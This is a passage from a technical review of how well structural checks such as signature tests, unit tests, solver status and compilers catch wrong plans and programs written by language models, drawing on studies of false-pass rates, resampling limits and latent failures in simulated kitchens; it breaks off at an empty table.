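A structural check rejects a wrong plan only if the plan's form or steps are also faulty. When early planners misunderstood a request, they often also invented a tool or left out an argument, and the check caught the plan for that reason. As models learn to write well-formed plans, a larger share of their remaining errors resemble the `max` in the kettle program, which breaks no rule, so f rises towards 1.

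The two worked examples can represent an old planner and a new one. Both get 40% of requests right. Half of the old planner's wrong plans have a structural fault, compared with 5% of the new planner's. The pass rate across all plans rises from 68% to 95%, so a developer who tracks only that rate will see a large improvement, even though the new planner fulfils no more requests than the old one.

Real models usually improve in both respects, which can hide the change. If p rises to 0.8 while t is 0.99 and f is 0.95, a passing plan is correct about 81% of the time. An unchecked plan would be correct 80% of the time, so nearly all of the confidence in a passing plan comes from the planner's accuracy.

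Shrestha and colleagues' experiment provides a little evidence on the first part of this argument. After one repair, 23% of turns still ended in an invalid plan with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-32B, both open models, against 4% with GPT-5 mini. The test therefore had fewer plans to reject with the strongest of the three models, but these figures don't measure how many of the accepted plans were wrong.

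Iyengar measured f directly for programs that had to pass unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected answers. The check was the basic tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a much larger set of tests was used to determine which programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests, f, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by f almost matched the ranking by ability (correlation 0.97). All of these models are now old. The pattern also appeared on a second set of problems with 10 models.

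Unit tests use expected answers, so they contain some information about what the person wanted. Checks of signatures and preconditions contain less, so they are unlikely to stay reliable for longer than unit tests as models improve.

A passing program from a strong model is still more likely to be correct than one from a weak model. Suppose t = 1, and a weak model gets 10% of programs right and a strong one 90%. With Iyengar's values of f, 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. However, a pass is weaker evidence for the strong model, because it multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 3, compared with about 67 for the weak model.

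Iyengar also tested 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. For 16 of them, wrong answers from the stronger of two generators scored above a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the weaker one. The difference disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A pass-or-fail check has no threshold to adjust, so removing such a difference requires a different check.

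### Drawing plans until one passes

Because checks take little compute, a planner can write plan after plan and keep the first that passes. On a single task, this does not make the accepted plan more likely to be correct than the formula gives. If the planner starts afresh each time, the fifth plan comes from the same distribution as the first, with the same p, t and f. A fifth plan that passes after four rejections is therefore exactly as likely to be correct as a first plan that passes.

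The calculation takes two quantities. Let a = pt be the chance that a new plan is correct and passes, and s = pt + (1 − p)f the chance that it passes at all. The first passing plan is number k, and is correct, with probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding these terms for the first N plans gives the chance of ending up with a correct plan:

S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar proves that the same expression holds if the system draws N plans and picks one at random from those that passed. The first factor, a/s, is the formula from before and does not depend on N. Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling. The second factor is the chance that at least one plan passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

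With p = 0.4, t = 0.95 and f = 0.5, the chance of success is 38% after one plan, 50% after two, 54% after three and 55.7% after five. More plans can't raise it above 55.9%. Five plans have a 92% chance of including at least one correct plan, but the check can't distinguish it from wrong plans that also pass. With f = 0.95, the maximum is 40%, and the chance reaches 39.9% after two plans.

This planner will therefore never match one that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt, however many plans it draws. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in code generation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from a range of models and used HumanEval's basic tests as the check. Even when they assumed unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. One wrong program was supposed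 to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

The ceiling disappears only if f is zero. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, f is zero when the aim is a valid plan, because VAL rejects every plan that misses the written goal. Discarding failures and sampling again then eventually produces a valid plan, if the model has some chance of writing one. When the aim is to meet the customer's actual request, f is zero only if the conditions for a proof hold.

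Running a signature check again does not help either, because it gives the same verdict on the same plan every time. Verdicts from language models acting as judges do vary, and a majority vote among them can raise or lower the ceiling. Iyengar shows that the ceiling falls whenever the vote increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of judge calls from one to nine made a pass slightly weaker evidence of a correct answer. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, while acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally smaller increase. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by up to 4.8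 points. An additional check is useful only if it rejects wrong plans that the existing checks accept.

### Why the plans kept on hard tasks are more often wrong

The ceiling applies to one task at a time. Over a mixture of tasks, if a system samples plans until one passes, the passing plan is less reliable the more rejections came before it. Those rejections don't change the next plan, but they are evidence that the task is probably hard. Easy tasks usually produce a passing plan on the first try, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where p is low.

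Stroebl and colleagues include a simple model of this, with values that they estimated from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The check accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. On an easy task, a passing answer is correct 96% of the time, and on a hard task only 37% of the time. The consequences for successive attempts are as follows:

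| Attempt on which an answer first passes | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that the passing answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

After one attempt, the system has a correct answer for 56% of tasks, a wrong one for 11% and none for 33%. With unlimited attempts, it has an answer for every task, but 28% of the answers are wrong. The additional attempts add about 16 points of correct answers and 17 points of wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop when it still has no answer after two attempts, and report that.

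Experiments with actual programs led to a similar conclusion. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama family, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

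Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure, and had human experts re-examine a sample of the passing answers. Among problems that needed two attempts, 28% of the passing answers were wrong, compared with 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that judged the answers found far fewer errors. In the hardest group, they marked only 24% and 13% of the answers wrong, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated f.

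These studies cover programs and mathematical answers, so the rates for plans may be quite different. The argument about hard tasks still applies to plans, because it assumes only that tasks differ in difficulty and that the check accepts some wrong plans. To measure t and f, a developer has to label a sample of plans by hand, including some that failed the check, because these rates are defined over all correct and all wrong plans.

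Using average values of t and f can also make the prediction inaccurate if they vary from task to task. When Iyengar used average rates for the judges on GPQA, the formula predicted that nine judge calls would add 10.0 points to the success rate with 64 answers per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points. With separate rates for each task in the labelled sample, the formula predicted 4.6.

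## How often do plans pass the checks and still turn out wrong?

Measuring this takes two verdicts on the same output: one from the check, and one from a more trustworthy test of whether the output is right. The studies below report both verdicts, but for close relatives of plans, not for plans themselves:

- A planning problem is a PDDL file with the objects, starting state and goal, from which a conventional planner finds the plan.
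- An optimisation program describes a decision to a solver, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The solver then searches for the best choice.
- A machine controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors and valves, over and over, for as long as the machine runs.

Language models write all three from a request in ordinary language, and all three face the same kinds of check as plans.

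### Planning problems that a planner can solve

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave models English descriptions of tasks in three simple worlds, where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. They also supplied the PDDL action descriptions, so the models only had to write the problem file. A file counted as solvable if it parsed and a planner found a plan for it that VAL accepted. It counted as correct if it described the same task as a reference file.

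Zuo and colleagues turned each of the two files into a graph of objects and facts, added every fact that the goal implied, and tested whether the two graphs had the same structure. Comparing the text of the files would not work, because there are many ways to write the same goal. For example, a goal that fixes the place of every block implies that the robot's hand is empty, even if the file doesn't mention the hand.

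With GPT-4o, 94.4% of the files were solvable but only 24.8% were correct, so about 26% of the solvable files were correct (24.8/94.4). 93% of the wrong files passed the check, so a pass raised the chance that a file was correct by less than two percentage points.

The check is this weak because VAL compares the plan with a goal that the model itself wrote. If the model mistranslates the request, as in the kettle example, a plan that achieves the wrong goal still passes.

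The 26% figure probably understates how many of the resulting plans would work. Models often declared object types in two worlds whose action descriptions have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored these declarations. A file can also differ from the reference and still lead to a good plan, for instance if it omits part of the goal that the plan achieves anyway. In Huang and Zhang's block-stacking experiment, nearly all the plans that a solver derived from GPT-4o's files were correct.

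### Task texts that make faithful answers wrong

Some of the apparent model errors on *Planetarium* come from errors in the benchmark itself. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) noticed that models did strikingly badly on floor-tile tasks and read the failures by hand. They found that half of the floor-tile texts (3,086 of 6,172) contain two errors.

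Software fills in templates to produce the texts. In the defective texts, each sentence about a robot's position names the robot where it should name a tile, as in "The robot is at tile robot1". Each sentence about which tile lies above or to the right of another swaps the two tiles. A model that follows such a text faithfully produces a mirrored floor with a robot that isn't on any real tile, and the comparison marks the file wrong.

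Vaccarino and colleagues tested four models on a sample of 300 *Planetarium* tasks, 58 of which had defective texts. All four models scored zero on those 58. After the researchers corrected the texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 52 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 49. Correcting only one of the two errors in the texts recovered at most six tasks. The errors had gone unnoticed because software both wrote the texts and scored the answers, and neither process produced an error message.

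The defect very probably affects GPT-4o's original score. The 2024 evaluation used all 6,172 floor-tile tasks, the same number as in the release Vaccarino and colleagues audited, and the defective ones make up 19% of the full test set. Vaccarino and colleagues did not re-test GPT-4o, but the counts limit how large the effect can be. If GPT-4o also scored zero on the defective tasks, between 30% and 33% of its solvable files for the other tasks were correct, instead of 26%. Even if it had solved corrected versions of all the defective tasks, the share would be at most 47%. In either case, most of GPT-4o's solvable files were wrong by the benchmark's definition.

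### Newer models on planning problems

On the 242 sampled tasks with sound texts, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct file for 239 (99%) and Haiku 4.5 for 174 (72%). Every file from both models parsed and ran far enough to be compared with the reference, so both models scored the same on the check, even though Haiku 4.5 failed on more than a quarter of the tasks.

Vaccarino and colleagues also made this count for logic puzzles that the same models translated into a formal language and for constraint programs that the models wrote, which describe scheduling and similar problems to a solver. The table combines the results for both models and leaves out the defective floor-tile tasks.

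| Output | Correct among all outputs | Share of wrong outputs that run | Correct among outputs that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic translations (5,020) | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Constraint programs (346) | 36% | 39% | 59% |
| Planning problems (484) | 85% | 100% | 85% |

Running the output was informative only for constraint programs, where most wrong programs crashed or failed to reach a meaningful result. For planning problems, it gave no information. In the first two rows, "correct" means that the final answer was right, and a faulty translation can produce a right answer by luck.

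In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used a stricter filter. A file had to parse, fit the action descriptions, be solvable, yield a plan that VAL accepted, and pass a language model's check against the task description. The model that wrote the file had up to three attempts.

On 60 *Planetarium* tasks, this filter accepted 30 files from GPT-4.1-mini. Of those, 12 matched the reference except for object names, and at most 16 described the same task. Newer models did much better. The filter accepted all 59 GPT-5.5 files that finished in time, and 55 (93%) described the same task as the reference. All 60 files from Claude Opus 4.7 did too. The sample almost certainly included few of the defective floor-tile texts, because faithful answers to those would have failed.

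These tasks are now too easy to show how often the best models write files that pass the filter but are wrong. Rosa and colleagues also tried harder problems, in which actions take time or use up quantities such as fuel. Depending on the model and whether the prompt included a worked example, the filter accepted 93% to 100% of the files, but only 7% to 27% of those matched the reference.

Some of the remaining 73% to 93% may also have been correct. Rosa and colleagues had no test of equivalent meaning for these problems, so they could only check whether a file had the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference. The same check rejected 14 of Opus 4.7's 60 *Planetarium* files, all of which described the right task. The true share of correct files on the harder problems could therefore be anywhere from the matching share up to 100%. The researchers also read 24 outputs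 from various tasks. The language-model critic had accepted 12 of these, and the researchers judged 3 of those 12 unfaithful to the description.

### Optimisation programs that the solver calls optimal

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, had 11 general-purpose models write programs for Gurobi, a commercial solver, on 561 tasks. Gurobi returns the status OPTIMAL when it has found the best solution to the problem as the program describes it. If a model writes a program that plans deliveries but leaves out the limit on what each van can carry, Gurobi will report an optimal plan with overloaded vans, probably at a lower cost than that of the true optimum.

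Li and colleagues compared the objective value, which the solver minimises or maximises, with a verified value for each task. Of 6,171 programs, 4,602 returned OPTIMAL, and 338 of those had the wrong objective value. The other 93% of passing programs were right, and the rate ranged from 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for Qwen 3 32B.

They also tested five smaller models that other researchers had trained to write optimisation programs. Of the 458 programs from these models that returned OPTIMAL, 166 gave the wrong objective value, so only 64% gave the right one.

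A pass was less reliable for the specialised models because only 10% of their programs gave the right value, compared with 69% for the general-purpose models. The check accepted 7% of the specialised models' programs that failed to give the right value, compared with 18% for the general-purpose models. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues ran the specialised models' programs under a tight memory limit, and some programs that ran out of memory or time may have been sound.

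The errors were also unevenly spread over the tasks. Five tasks required column generation, which adds variables to the problem while solving it. On these, 41 of the general-purpose models' 55 programs returned OPTIMAL, but only 15 of the 41 (37%) had the right objective. A developer who relied on the overall figure of 93% would greatly overestimate the chance that a passing program for such a task is correct.

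Some of the programs with the right objective value may still be wrong, because, as Li and colleagues note, a matching value does not prove that a program returns the decisions the task asked for.

### Machine controllers that compile

Programmable logic controllers are industrial computers that run factory machinery. They repeat a cycle called a scan, in which they read their inputs, run their program once and update their outputs. The output of one scan can depend on what happened many scans earlier, so a program may behave correctly at first and go wrong later.

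In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 301 controller tasks, each with a reference program that the models could not see. They ran each generated program on the same sequence of inputs as the reference and compared every output after every scan. The table shows the results, grouped by the length of the reference program, for eight models that each wrote one program per task without further help.

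| Length of reference program | Tasks | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Gap in points | Correct among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 lines | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 96% |
| 21–40 lines | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 91% |
| 41–80 lines | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 75% |
| Over 80 lines | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 67% |

Among programs that compiled, about one in 25 of the shortest were wrong, compared with one in three of the longest, although the group of longest programs contains only 27 tasks.

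The compiler accepted a larger share of the wrong programs in the longest group (47%) than in the shortest (29%), but harder tasks account for most of the decline. If the compiler had accepted only 29% of the wrong programs in the longest group, 77% of those that compiled would have been correct, still far below 96%. Longer plans may well show the same pattern, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake that breaks no rule, but these data are not a test of that.

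The results also fit the earlier argument that checks become less informative as planners improve. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the weakest of the eight models, got 58% of the tasks right, and 26% of its wrong programs compiled. GPT-5.5, the strongest, got 84% right, and 79% of its wrong programs compiled. The six models in between roughly followed this trend. Of the GPT-5.5 programs that compiled, 87% were correct, only slightly more than the 84% of all its programs.

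This trend is weaker for the optimisation programs. Gurobi returned OPTIMAL for about 10% of the weakest general-purpose model's failures and 20% of the strongest model's, with considerable scatter among the models in between.

### Do the checks at least rank systems correctly?

In several of these comparisons, the system that passed the checks more often was not the one that was right more often. In those cases, the pass rate was not good enough even for a developer who only wants to choose the better of two systems and may not need accurate rates.

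Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 models, all now old, on 13,203 *Planetarium* tasks. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed, but was among the worst at matching the reference. The defective texts can't explain this, because they make up only about 2% of the full dataset the tasks came from.

Among stronger systems, the one that passes a check more often can also be right less often, though the gaps are smaller. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 produced more programs with the status OPTIMAL than GPT-5.5 (478 to 470) but fewer right answers (442 to 447). Chen and colleagues compared published methods for generating controllers, which they had to adapt to their tasks. Programs from their version of LLM4PLC compiled most often, at 90.5%, but only 74.4% behaved correctly. With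 their version of Agents4PLC, 88.2% of programs compiled and 76.3% behaved correctly.

In these two cases the differences in correctness are small, and a developer who chose by pass rate would have lost little. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger discrepancies in *SemaPLC*. Their 65 tasks required new control logic for an existing factory project, and they gave each result two scores from 0 to 100. The static score, computed without running the program, is the percentage of required structural features that its text contains. The dynamic score measures how closely the program's outputs match those of a hidden reference program.

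Across seven language models, methods with similar static scores differed sharply in their dynamic scores. Tu and colleagues' system, also called SemaPLC, averaged a dynamic score of 52.2, while the best other method averaged 31.4. The static scores therefore did not reflect differences in behaviour that would matter a great deal in a factory.

SemaPLC accepts a program only after compiling it, running it with test inputs, and comparing the outputs with what the request implies. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o and tried it on their 301 tasks. It accepted 75 programs, of which 69 (92%) were correct. It accepted 6 of the 163 wrong programs (4%), whereas without SemaPLC, 43% of GPT-4o's wrong programs compiled. However, half of the 138 correct programs never received a current acceptance.

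### Why these rates cannot be averaged

The share of passing outputs that were correct ranges from 26% to 100% across these studies. Averaging these figures would not give the reliability of a passing plan, partly because none of the outputs are plans.

Passing some checks is much stronger evidence of correctness than passing others. In Chen and colleagues' trial, SemaPLC's acceptance test let through 4% of wrong programs. The solver's status let through 18% of wrong outputs from general-purpose models, and the test of whether a planning problem runs let through all the wrong ones.

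The meaning of "correct" varies just as much. Rosa and colleagues' matching test fails some sound files, and comparing objective values can pass some unsound programs. Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters by applying different tests to the same controllers. In one task, the program had to shift values along a row of four outputs, one place at a time. GPT-4o's program assigned them in the wrong order, so each new value filled the whole row at once. Two scans later, a reset cleared all four outputs, and from then on the program agreed with the reference.

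This program would pass a test that checks only the final outputs. Among programs that five models wrote directly, 98 of the 157 that misbehaved would also have passed. Under that test, 96% of the programs that compiled would have counted as correct, compared with 88% when Chen and colleagues compared the outputs after every scan.

Reference answers also contain errors, and not only in *Planetarium*. Tu and colleagues took 117 of their tasks from an earlier benchmark, and engineers who audited those tasks found faulty correctness tests for 43. Vaccarino and colleagues had to correct or replace reference answers for two of their other benchmarks. Such faults can make correct outputs look wrong or wrong outputs look correct, so their net effect is unpredictable.

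Finally, an average depends on which systems and tasks the researchers included. The pooled share for all 16 of Li and colleagues' models is 90%, but it is 93% for the general-purpose models and 64% for the specialised ones. If they had tested ten specialised models instead of five, with the same results, the pooled share would have fallen to 88% without any model being less reliable.

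## Which errors pass when every step is valid?

A check can reject a plan only for breaking a written rule. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists seven types of tool-call error. A signature check catches four of them: invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and malformed output. The other three are wrong argument values, missing calls and repeated calls, and a plan can contain any of these even when every call fits its signature. The errors that pass differ mainly in what information a checker would need to catch them.

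### Six kinds of surviving error

One such error is a wrong argument of the right type. Suppose the planner writes order number 181 instead of 118. If order 181 exists and contains delivered goods, the program runs and refunds the wrong customer. A checker could catch this by confirming that the order number appears in the customer's message. The same test wouldn't catch `refund(k1, 45)`, which refunds the right kettle at the other kettle's price, because 45 is a real price from the order. The checker would also need a rule that the refund must match the item's price.

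Forcing models to write calls in a valid format does little to prevent wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of this. The Llama and Mistral models already used a valid format every time, and their accuracy did not change. With Qwen3-8B, the share of calls in a valid format rose by 15.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 5.5 points.

Some wrong values are guesses. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists cases in which a model chose a missing value without asking the user, and a checker can catch these only if it has a record of which values the user supplied. Other wrong values appear after planning. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) reports an example from autoMate, an agent that operates graphical software, in which the layer between the planner and the executor replaced a requested 200-pixel scroll with one of 500 pixels.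 To catch this error, a checker has to inspect the call that the executor receives instead of the one in the plan.

A missing step is easy to catch if a later step needs its result. Without `get_items`, the kettle program would use `items` before defining it. But if the customer adds "and email me a receipt" and the plan stops after issuing the refund, nothing fails, because no later step uses the email. A repair can cause the same omission by deleting a step that failed a check. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), a set of tests for data-analysis agents, an agent left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Its later steps still ran, but on the wrong sample. To catch such omissions, a checker needs a list of everything the request requires, including unstated steps such as switching off the stove.

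A plan can also put steps in an order that the tools allow but the person does not want. Suppose the customer writes "check the amount with me first", and the planner puts the refund before the message. The tools accept either order, and both end in the same recorded state, so even a test of the final state passes. The checker needs a rule about the order of the steps. *SafeMind* (2025), a study of household robots, includes such rules. For example, the robot must put the fruit in the blender before switching it on, and must pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

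The `max` in the kettle program is a wrong selection rule. A checker can catch it only with a formal version of "cheaper", which usually nobody has written. Comparisons and aggregations go wrong in the same way. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a clinical query that picks patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. *TAHOE* (2026) describes a database query that returned a single top result although the user wanted ties included. If both kettles cost 30 pounds, `min` would make a similar mistake by returning the first one without reporting the tie, when the planner should have asked which kettle the customer meant.

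A wrong rule can give the right answer by chance. `items[0]` selects the first kettle in the list, which is the cheaper one in order 118. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) counts a database query as wrong if it gives the right result only for the database's current contents. A checker could expose `items[0]` by running the plan on an invented order that lists the more expensive kettle first, but only if it had the right answer for that order.

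A plan can also have a side effect that the state model does not record. Suppose the shop charges for delivery on orders under £50, and the refund tool recalculates the total. Refunding k1 leaves £45 of goods in the order, so the tool adds a delivery charge. The state has no field for charges, so the simulation does not show it. To catch this, a checker would need a field for delivery charges and a refund effect that updates it.

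*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of information for household robots. Its simulator checks each action's preconditions and separately checks for 41 causes of hazards, each defined by an action, an object and the object's properties. The simulator can flag using a microwave with a metal spoon inside as a hazard, even if every precondition holds, only because the state records what the spoon is made of.

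Finally, the planner can misinterpret the goal and plan consistently for the wrong one. It might interpret the customer's message as a request for the difference in price and write `refund(k2, 15)`. Any check based on the same interpretation will accept the plan, as with the mistranslated goals described earlier. Catching the error requires interpreting the message separately or asking the customer before issuing the refund.

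### Which of these errors leave traces in the data?

A checker can catch some errors without knowing the request, because they produce odd intermediate results. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the merge paired every row of one with every row of the other, producing 25 rows. A checker that knows the size of both inputs can flag this before the merge runs. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports a merge that inflated a table 260-fold without an error message. A simple rule that flags more than fivefold growth caught it.

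Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that records what each step reads and produces and checks later steps against those records. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". It rejects the filter only after listing every value in the column, because a value missing from a partial preview may still appear further down.

On 1,054 tasks, errors in transforming data, such as bad merges, appeared in 3.7% of the results RADAR delivered, compared with 12.4% for DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent. The gap was smaller for errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows, which appeared in 15.6% of RADAR's results and 17.6% of DS-STAR's. RADAR also searches its sources differently, so its checks may not account for the whole difference. The pattern is still what one would expect, because a bad merge is often visible in the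 data, while whether a selection is wrong depends on the question.

Selection errors can also come from not knowing what the data mean. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from European Union statistics, three times each. Without a description of the datasets, 71 of the 90 programs ran, but 46 of those gave a wrong answer. In 39 runs, the main error was a filter that selected the wrong slice of the data. When the model also received a card explaining the dataset's codes and units, only 4 runs had that error. A checker without the card would have no basis for questioning a code that exists in the dataset but doesn't mean what the model took it to mean.

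### Latent failures in a simulated kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured several of these errors together. A latent failure violates no stated precondition and produces no error message, but spoils the result. An immediate failure violates a precondition, as when a robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge.

Lu and colleagues built a model of a kitchen, with 77 actions and 262 objects, from recipes on two how-to websites. Six language models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, which involve about 27 actions on average. The prompt included the objects, the actions and their preconditions, so the language models had all the information they needed to avoid immediate failures.

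The executor simulates a plan in two phases. First, it runs a precondition loop like the one described earlier and records any violation as an immediate failure. After each action, it also updates properties that the preconditions ignore. For example, if raw meat touches a surface, the surface becomes contaminated, and so does the next food that touches it. In the second phase, the executor checks the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on, and records each as a latent failure.

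The main example is a robot that prepares chicken and a salad:

1. The robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board. The preconditions hold, and the board becomes contaminated.
2. It cooks the chicken. This makes the chicken safe to eat but does nothing to the board.
3. It cuts vegetables on the same board. The preconditions do not require a clean board, so the action succeeds, and the vegetables become contaminated.
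4. It serves the food. This action succeeds too, and only the final inspection finds the contaminated vegetables.

Washing the board after the first step or cutting the vegetables first would have prevented the failure. Lu and colleagues call the failure irreversible because no later step can undo the contamination. Their executor would accept the vegetables if the robot cooked them, but the dish would no longer be a salad. Forgetting the salt in a soup is reversible, since the robot can add it later.

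A precondition test could catch the contaminated salad if the serving action required uncontaminated food, and the mistake would then be an immediate failure. Whether a failure is latent therefore depends on where the model's builders put the rule, but in either case they have to record contamination in the state.

The share of plans with at least one latent failure ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% for GPT-5.4. These figures include many plans that also had immediate failures, because the executor keeps running after a violated precondition. A developer who screens plans would discard those, so the relevant plans are the ones without immediate failures. According to the published counts, 81 of the 600 plans had no immediate failures, and 38 of these (47%) had a latent failure.

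With GPT-5.4, 26 of 100 plans had no immediate failure, and 13 of those had no latent failures either. The precondition test was therefore fairly strict, accepting only 13 of the 87 flawed plans (15%). But because only 13 plans were free of both kinds of failure, half of the 26 plans that passed were flawed.

Lu and colleagues found that the most common cause of latent failures was losing track of how a property spreads by contact. In one plan, GPT-5.4 had the robot handle raw bacon at step 14 and pick up bread with unwashed hands at step 46. The other causes were missing unstated requirements, such as washing an egg before cracking it, and neglecting what should happen once the dish is ready, such as turning off the oven.

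### Why feedback on each step did not help

Lu and colleagues tried several ways of reducing GPT-5.4's failures. In ReAct, an established method, the model chooses one action at a time and gets the result before choosing the next. In their own method, counterfactual foresight, the model gets no feedback. Instead, they prompt it to work through two sets of questions before committing to each step. The first set covers the state of the kitchen and whether the step's preconditions hold, and the second covers whether the step creates a hazard. They also tested each set on its own.

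| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| ReAct, with feedback after each step | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Full counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Step-by-step feedback almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by more than three quarters, and the share of plans with no failure of either kind fell from 13% to 10%. A developer who watched only for error messages would have missed this decline. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the feedback contains no sign of a latent failure, while the extra actions the model adds when it replans create more chances to cause one.

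Safety checks alone halved latent failures, but state tracking alone did not reduce them. A record that the cutting board has touched raw chicken doesn't help if the planner doesn't account for the risk of contamination. With both, 54% of plans were free of failures.

The foresight prompt names hazards that the final inspection checks for, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables, so this improvement shows that a planner can apply such rules when reminded of them. It reveals little about hazards the prompt doesn't list. GPT-5.4 also ran at a high reasoning setting with the foresight prompt and a low one with the ordinary prompt, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The method helped weaker models much less, and every plan from Llama 3.3 70B still had at least one failure.

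### What can a hand-built kitchen show?

A model like this makes comparisons easy to repeat because it applies the same rules to every plan. It also shows that a plan can satisfy all the stated preconditions and still do harm, though one clear example would be enough to show this. The percentages are less general because they depend on which rules the builders wrote.

Some of those rules are strict. Every egg starts out dirty, so a plan that cracks one straight from the fridge has a latent failure, although many people cook that way. Lu and colleagues also mention a cake without baking powder as a latent failure, but none of the final tests in their published algorithm checks for missing ingredients, so such a cake could count as a success. The true rate of spoiled dishes could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one, and nobody cooked the plans to check. The rates also do not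 carry over to a shop's refund system, because kitchens have many hazards that spread by contact.

Similar gaps appear in other researchers' environments. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models. One of them, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous. In one example from the study, a robot adds salt to a dish without first checking how salty it is.

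Farag and colleagues found that Gemini-3-pro identified 99% of unsafe actions when asked about them one at a time. Of the full plans it wrote for household tasks, 78% were both safe and successful, the best result among nine models. Some of the other 22% may have been safe but unsuccessful. Even so, a model's ability to identify an unsafe action evidently does not guarantee that it will avoid that action in a long plan.

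### Constraints that are missing, too loose or too strict

When a language model writes a program for a solver, the errors usually lie in the description of the problem, as with the missing limit on what each van can carry. The description can also be wrong in other ways. In an invented example, a trader must open exactly two of three market stalls, which would earn 50, 40 and 30 pounds a day. The best choice is the first two stalls, which earn 90 pounds a day.

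- If the program omits the rule about the number of stalls, the solver opens all three and reports 120 pounds.
- If the program says "at most two", the solver still finds the right answer. But if the second and third stalls start losing 10 and 20 pounds a day, it will open only the first.
- If the program adds a rule that neighbouring stalls cannot both open, the solver picks the first and third and reports 80 pounds.

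A program that is too loose can return an answer that breaks the trader's rules, and the solver still reports success. The solver also reports success when a program is too strict but leaves at least one allowed answer, though that answer may not be the best. If the program excludes every answer, the failure is visible.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in 100 combinatorial problems, which require finding a good combination among very many, as in scheduling or packing. The models wrote three kinds of program: their own search algorithm in Python, constraints for a solver through a Python library, and constraints for the same solver in MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems. While writing, a model received feedback only on whether the program ran, finished in time and returned output in the right format. A verifier then checked the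 answers, and the table shows the share of correctly formatted answers it accepted.

| Form of the program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
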